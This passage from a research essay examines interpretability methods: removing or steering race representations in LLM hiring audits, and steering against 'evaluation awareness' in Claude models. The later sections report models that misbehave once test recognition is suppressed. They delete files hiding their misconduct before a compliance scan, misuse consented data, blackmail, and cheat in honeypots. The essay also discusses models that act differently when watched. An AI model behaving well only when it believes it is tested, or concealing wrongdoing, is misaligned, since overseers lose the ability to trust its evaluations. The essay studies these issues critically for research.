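These attempts to reduce bias all remove or suppress the model's representation of race. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) strengthened it instead. The paper tested Llama 3 models on word-association tasks, in which the model matches "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". The 70B base model paired "black" with the negative word 64.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After alignment, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, the figure rose to 91.4%. Yet the aligned model almost never agreed when asked directly whether black people are associated with such things.

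Sun and colleagues think that the aligned model represents "black" and "white" as colours. To test this, they patched activations from these words into a question about whether a hidden word refers to race or colour. The aligned 8B model then favoured the answer "colour", as it did when the original prompt mentioned colours. When the activations came from names like DeShawn and Jake, it favoured "race".

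The researchers then took the activations of "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and put them into the word-association prompts. In the aligned 8B model, the biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Early layers mattered most. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples in which the two words refer to race reduced the figure to 42.4%, but also made the model less likely to answer other questions about race. Training all layers raised the share of answers without a clear choice from 0.7% to 16.8%, while training only the early layers raised it to 3.7%.

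Adding race and removing it can both reduce bias, but the two edits act on different concepts. Karvonen and Marks edit what a model represents about a particular candidate's race, while Sun and colleagues edit whether it represents an ambiguous word as referring to race at all. Nobody in Sun and colleagues' prompts has a race that could change, so their experiment measures neither an all-else-equal nor a within-group effect of race. Their edit also changes what the task is about. When a model represents "black" as a colour and pairs it with "revolver", the pairing may not reflect a view about people, although Sun and colleagues count any pairing as biased if it can plausibly be read as racial.

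The two results may have a common explanation. Sun and colleagues suggest that when a model recognises race, its safety training suppresses the stereotype. If that training also makes the model favour Black people whenever it recognises that race is involved, then adding race to the word associations would reduce an anti-Black bias, and removing race from the résumés would reduce a pro-Black one. Two findings support this. When Sun and colleagues used names instead of "black" and "white", the aligned 70B model chose the anti-Black pairing 38.5% of the time, which is below chance. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten models before and after alignment and found that alignment increased the advantage of Black candidates in hiring about fivefold.

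This remains a conjecture, and it wouldn't explain why the small Gemma model favoured White applicants. It could be tested by strengthening a model's representation of race as it processes Karvonen and Marks's résumés. If the conjecture is right, the gap in favour of Black candidates should widen.

### What an ablation leaves behind

A lender might remove the race direction from its model and claim that the model no longer discriminates. The loan network shows how this claim can be true in one sense and false in another. The original network does not use the applicant's group, but suppose it now uses it a little, with weights *w* = (0.3, 1.025), so that the score is 0.3*A* + *B*. The lender finds a direction from pairs of files that differ only in group, which gives *a* = (1, 0), and sets every activation to the same position along it, as Karvonen and Marks do. The score becomes 0.82*B* plus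 a constant.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score if only the group changes | 0.3 | 0 |
| Gap between the groups' average scores | 0.9 | 0.49 |
| Change in score if only the neighbourhood changes | 1 | 0.82 |

The all-else-equal effect is gone, so an audit with matched pairs would find no difference. More than half of the within-group effect remains, because most of group 1 still lives in neighbourhood 1 and living there still raises the network's output. The neighbourhood has less effect than before, because its direction overlaps with the group's. Whether the remaining gap is discrimination depends on whether the lender is allowed to use the neighbourhood, which we can't determine from the network's internals.

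A model may use a neighbourhood or college as a clue to race and then react to race, or it may weigh the neighbourhood or college directly. Removing the race direction can block only the first effect. In Karvonen and Marks's test, the preference for Howard and Morehouse largely disappeared after this removal, so it probably depended on inferred race. That is encouraging, but the test covered only four colleges, and it doesn't show whether the same would happen with postcodes. Nor does it show how large the gap would be between real Black and White applicants, whose résumés differ in many ways at once.

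A name may also affect a model's decision through a related concept. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that steering along a direction for expertise changed hiring rates in Gemma and Llama models. If a model associates some names with more expertise, removing the race direction will stop this only where the association depends on that direction. The effect of race or gender can also depend on what a candidate's profile leaves out. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, aligned models favoured Black and female candidates over others with the same qualifications, but penalised them when the profile omitted their work experience, so an audit that used only complete profiles would miss the penalty.

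The opposite worry is that a model can pass the audit while race remains available inside it. In the preliminary draft *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. They found no gap in approvals, so the effect of the name, all else equal, was about zero. They then averaged the difference between the activations for Black and White names and added a multiple of it to the model's activations on individual applications. In the middle layers, steering White applicants' applications towards the Black average turned nearly all approvals into denials, while steering in the other direction had much less effect. In Qwen2.5 14B, the asymmetry was reversed.

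Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing outputs isn't enough. But they added 5 to 40 times the average difference that changing a name makes, which put the model in states that no name produces. The experiment shows how the later layers can respond to an exaggerated signal, but it doesn't overturn the finding that names made no difference to the actual decisions. Their security argument is stronger. They could also make the model consistently biased by fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer, so a model that is fair today may be easy to corrupt.

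### Remedies that need no theory of race

An employer who wants a model to give Emily and Lakisha the same answer can run the same application under both names and check that the answers match. This doesn't require knowing what race is or whether a direction in the model represents it. Someone who claims to have measured the effect of race by changing a direction has to show that the direction doesn't also represent social class. That mixture is harmless for the employer, because the class a name suggests shouldn't affect the decision either. A direction that mixes race with college is more of a problem, because a degree can be a real qualification.

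Editing a model has some practical advantages over the alternatives. Deleting names from résumés leaves in the colleges, which can also signal race. Instructions to avoid bias failed in Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts, and in Nguyen and Tan's experiments some instructions made Gemma more biased or led it to reject everyone. The midpoint edit also doesn't require knowing in advance which group the model favours, which can differ from one model to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on more than 24,000 paired job postings each. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 percentage points in favour of White candidates in 2023 to 0.61 in favour of Black candidates in 2024, and to no detectable gap in 2026. A fixed boost for Black candidates, introduced to correct the 2023 gap, would have widened the gap in 2024.

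An employer would have to test the newest models with its own prompts to find out whether they need such a remedy. The absence of a gap in 2026 is not enough to rule out the need, because the models that Karvonen and Marks tested also looked fair until the prompt mentioned a company.

The case for ablation is weaker in medicine. Ahsan and Wallace don't want the model's predictions to be equal across races, because some clinical factors that matter for treatment are more common in one group. They want to remove race only where it is irrelevant, which requires someone to decide for each medical condition whether race is relevant. In their realistic tests, an instruction in the prompt also worked better than ablation.

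Employers who use such an edit would need to monitor the overall interview rate as well as the gap between names. They would also need to check that the edited model still prefers the stronger of two résumés, which MMLU doesn't test.

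## A model's recognition that it is being tested

The audits of hiring models assume that a model treats an invented applicant as it would treat a real one. Developers make the same assumption when they check, before a release, whether a model will destroy evidence or blackmail someone. But models often notice that a scenario is a test. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 invented scenarios, known as honeypots, in which it could act unethically and escape notice. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, reports that the model remarked more than 80% of the time that it seemed to be in a test, and that it never misbehaved.

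Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", and call it "verbalised" if the model mentions it. A perfect score could mean that the model behaves well everywhere, or only when it thinks it is being tested. To find out which, developers suppress the features that seem to represent "this is a test" and see whether behaviour gets worse. But tests also tend to be fictional, oddly worded and full of suspicious coincidences, and a feature found by comparing tests with real use may represent any of these properties.

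### What a probe for tests may pick up

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* and two later papers show how easily the concepts mix. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes built from 200 prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot and 200 evaluation prompts. The probes separated the two kinds of prompt in every model, although more than 93.9% of each model's 3,000 responses gave no sign that the model recognised a test. But users write differently from benchmark designers, so a probe that only recognised exam questions would also do well. The probes also worked on base models, which have only been trained to predict text. This would be expected if the probes were detecting wording, though base models may also have learned about benchmarks from their training text.

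Trying a probe on a second data set helps. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) does this, but it plots how far each layer's score is from chance without showing the direction. A vector that ranked tests below real use would therefore look as strong as one that ranked them above, even though the reversal might mean that the vector follows some feature of the format. The shift described in the title is another reason for care, since a vector from a small model may reflect format more than one from a large model does.

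*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) concludes from its probes that models may easily identify current deception tests as artificial. Recognizing that something is artificial is slightly different from recognizing that it is a test, since a novel is artificial but does not test its reader.

### Fourteen directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's researchers chose 14 vectors that they had some reason to connect with evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features. During training, four of these had become more active on misalignment tests. The researchers found the other six less systematically, for example by looking at what was active when the model mentioned a test. The features' labels include "fake or suspicious content", "fantasy / fiction", "rationalism and AI safety" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four vectors came from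 subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another, for example "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". Only two of the 14 vectors are directly about an AI being tested.

The researchers then steered against one vector at a time, at every word. They adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest effect without garbling the output.

All 14 vectors reduced verbalised awareness on the honeypots. Some also produced misbehaviour, usually on 1–5% of prompts and at most on 8–9%. Ten random autoencoder features reduced verbalised awareness less and produced no misbehaviour. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of prompts.

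The effect depended heavily on the scenario. In a test of whether the model would sabotage research, misbehaviour rose from none of 50 prompts to one or a few. In a test involving financial crimes, it stayed at zero. An earlier training snapshot of the model reacted more strongly. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but that the model had also improved in ways that don't depend on it.

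### Three explanations for worse behaviour

The steering may have stopped the model from recognizing the scenario as a test, as the experimenters intended. It may instead have suppressed something associated with tests, such as suspicion. Or it may have disrupted the model in general, and a disrupted model may use whatever tools it has been given.

The random features are a control for general disruption, and the honeypot results are evidence against disruption as the explanation. The random features had the same length as the chosen autoencoder features, so a push of that size was not enough on its own to cause misbehaviour. But Anthropic did not standardise the lengths of the four sentence-based vectors, so these may have pushed more or less strongly than the controls.

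That matters for the most striking example, which used one of the four. Before a compliance scan, the model could delete files that would reveal its misconduct. Normally it refused, without mentioning a test. The researchers then steered it away from "an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and towards "an AI having a conversation with a user". In a cheerful tone, it did its routine work and deleted the files, without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the model may have started taking every available action, or that the steering may have somewhat damaged its reasoning. The contrast also fits the scenario poorly, because the model was handling an automated message, not talking to a user.

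Suppressing random features as a control can't rule out that a change in behaviour came from losing a correlated concept. Suppressing a feature for train timetables, for example, leaves a model as suspicious as before. In longer conversations run by an auditing model, "fake or suspicious content" was one of two vectors whose suppression increased several kinds of bad behaviour. With it suppressed, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "do not use", and wrote that it was violating the policy. The unsteered model had refused, citing the warning, the lack of consent and the legal risk. The unsteered model may also have suspected a test, but a loss of ordinary wariness would explain the change equally well.

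Anthropic considers whether its vectors represent good behaviour as well as evaluation awareness. It thinks this less likely because the sentence pairs do not mention good or bad behaviour and the features do not appear to represent ethics. This is somewhat reassuring, but in Mueller, Lee and colleagues' experiments on artificial sentences, steering features that each helped to predict a single concept still shifted several concepts.

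The researchers also looked for an effect without steering, which can push a model into states it would not normally reach. They took 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the remaining responses, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted misalignment slightly better than chance, even when the researchers used only the activity on the prompt. This is weak evidence that the features matter in ordinary runs, because a clumsily written scenario might both look fake and make the wrongdoing easier to spot.

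The intended explanation is easier to confirm in a model whose behaviour in both settings is known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes models that Hua and his colleagues trained to act one way in evaluations and another in deployment. Steering brought out the deployment behaviour on prompts that would otherwise have triggered the evaluation behaviour, and the reverse, which shows that the method can work. There is no such known behaviour to check against in Sonnet 4.5, and a link between setting and behaviour that researchers trained in deliberately may be simpler than one that arose by itself.

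### Later models and other controls

Anthropic repeated the experiment on three later models. The table compares the results of the automated audits, in which one model sets up scenarios for another and a grader scores the behaviour.

| Model | Vectors suppressed | Control | Misaligned behaviour in audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ten autoencoder features, four contrasts | Random autoencoder features | Several vectors raised it, the strongest well beyond the controls |
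| Claude Opus 4.5 | Several autoencoder features, four contrasts | Random autoencoder features | Modest rise, with a weaker rise from the controls |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Four contrasts | Neutral sentence pairs | Moderate rise from one contrast, much less from the others and the controls |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Three contrasts | Neutral sentence pairs | Moderate rise from all three |

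For Opus 4.5, Anthropic attributes some of the rise, though probably not all, to steering itself, because random features had a similar effect. In tests of deception and sycophancy, suppressing some of the vectors made the model behave better, and random vectors sometimes changed the scores by as much. Blackmail increased slightly with some of the chosen vectors but not with random ones. Anthropic also ran multiple-choice biology questions to see whether the model was underperforming on purpose. Scores did not change significantly, which is evidence against a general loss of ability, at least on short tasks.

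A small effect could also mean that the steering had not removed the awareness. Hua wanted Anthropic to steer at several layers until verbalised awareness fell to zero. Someone replied that steering might achieve this by suppressing other traits, such as a willingness to say controversial things or an awareness of what influences one's decisions, while the model still recognised the test. Hua expects verbalised and unverbalised awareness to fall together, especially when the vector comes from contrasting prompts rather than from examples of a model mentioning tests.

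For Opus 4.6, Anthropic did steer at every layer, and measured what was left on the blackmail test. It used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, on 50 randomly chosen tokens (words or pieces of words) from each response. Steering nearly eliminated verbalised awareness, but unverbalised awareness remained fairly common. The measure is generous, however, because one suspicious description among the 50 was enough to count. If the oracle wrongly reported a test for 1% of tokens, independently of each other, it would flag

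$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

of responses from a model with no awareness at all. The fall is therefore more informative than the level.

The controls for Opus 4.6 were also better matched. Anthropic made them the same way as the test vectors, from pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These differences between similar sentences did not have the same effect as the test vectors. The controls don't show whether concepts close in meaning to testing would have that effect.

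The contrast between fiction and reality is closer to such a control. It was one of the two vectors with the broadest effects in Sonnet 4.5, but it had little effect in Opus 4.6, where only the contrast between testing and conversation clearly mattered. Losing a sense of fiction is therefore unlikely to explain the Opus 4.6 result. But steering towards "having a conversation with a user" might simply make a model more obliging to users, which could explain why the largest increases were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. The results for Mythos Preview suggest that this is not the full explanation, since its vectors came from other contrasts and also had their largest effect on cooperation with misuse.

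### Suspicion as part of spotting misuse

Anthropic itself suggests a more troubling explanation, that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and might do the same with real requests. Evaluation awareness would then be part of the caution that developers want, and suppressing it would remove some of that caution.

The concepts of being tested and being manipulated can be closely linked, as in one conversation with Mythos Preview. The model was playing a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace, and refused to help a user buy weapons-grade uranium. It never mentioned a test, but a tool that puts activations into words produced the description "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". A real buyer would also have been manipulating the model, so a vector taken from such conversations could represent either the test or the manipulation.

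For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used three contrasts: whether an agent recognises a test, whether someone is monitoring its output, and whether it behaves differently when observed. These concepts are different, since an agent can be monitored without being tested, as bank cashiers are when they serve real customers. Anthropic's earlier defence, that its contrasts do not mention good or bad behaviour, is less convincing for the third contrast, because an agent that changes its conduct when nobody is looking sounds badly behaved.

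Two ways of detecting awareness in the same model, a probe and the tool that describes activations, also agreed only weakly. On 465 transcripts of real programming work inside Anthropic, the description tool found unspoken awareness in about 0.3% of the model's turns. This is a useful check for false alarms, but programming seldom involves subjects such as blackmail or uranium, and Anthropic acknowledges that real high-stakes work might trigger the tool more often.

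Developers want to know how the model will behave in real use, and the suppression experiments could err in either direction. If they remove ordinary suspicion, they make the model look worse than it would be, and if they leave unspoken awareness of the test in place, they may make it look better. A result such as 8% is therefore hard to read as a forecast, or even as an upper or lower bound.

### Reading the awareness, or announcing the test

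More recent work relies partly on reading internal states. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes an investigator model that compares what the tested model wrote with verbal descriptions of its activations. In some transcripts the tested model seemed to take the situation for a fake test of whether it would refuse, and complied with the request anyway, so recognising a test does not always lead to good behaviour.

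*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge thought awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The judge's opinion is also worded as a causal claim, although it is based on association, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation.

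One can also change the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot on which models often cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses a single environment. The change in Fable 5.2 is far larger than most changes from steering, and the method doesn't require guessing which direction represents a test. However, the line both identifies the environment as a test and warns the model that someone is measuring its behaviour. A version saying that the environment is in live use and that someone reviews what agents do would help separate the effects of these two messages.

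### Harmfulness and refusal

Researchers have also separated harmfulness from refusal, two concepts that usually occur together. Models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a direction that makes a model refuse could easily be mistaken for one that represents harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Activations at the last word of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the full prompt, after the formatting that follows the request, grouped by whether the model would refuse.

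Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a task in which the two would produce different answers. They added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "No" or "Certainly". Models normally answer "No" for a harmless request. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

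The first result is stronger evidence. A push towards refusing would hardly produce "Certainly", so the harmfulness direction must carry something besides refusal. The unchanged "No" is harder to interpret, because models also use "No" to refuse. If the refusal direction promotes such words, it could keep the answer at "No" even after the model's judgement of the request had changed. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader asked whether answering "No" counts as refusing. The researchers replied that "refusal" is mainly a functional name, and that the direction may only elicit the wording of a refusal. Having the model choose between "harmful" and "harmless" would avoid using an answer that can also be a refusal.

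Harmfulness may not be a single concept either. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction can vary between categories of risk, whereas the refusal direction was more consistent.

Researchers could use the same design to study test recognition, though none of Anthropic's four suppression experiments used it. They could suppress the supposed test vector while a model reads two inputs: a genuine scam email in the middle of ordinary office work, and a harmless quiz that is obviously a benchmark. If the vector represents test recognition, the model should stop identifying the quiz as a test but still catch the scam. If it represents suspicion, the model should miss the scam but still recognise the quiz as a test.
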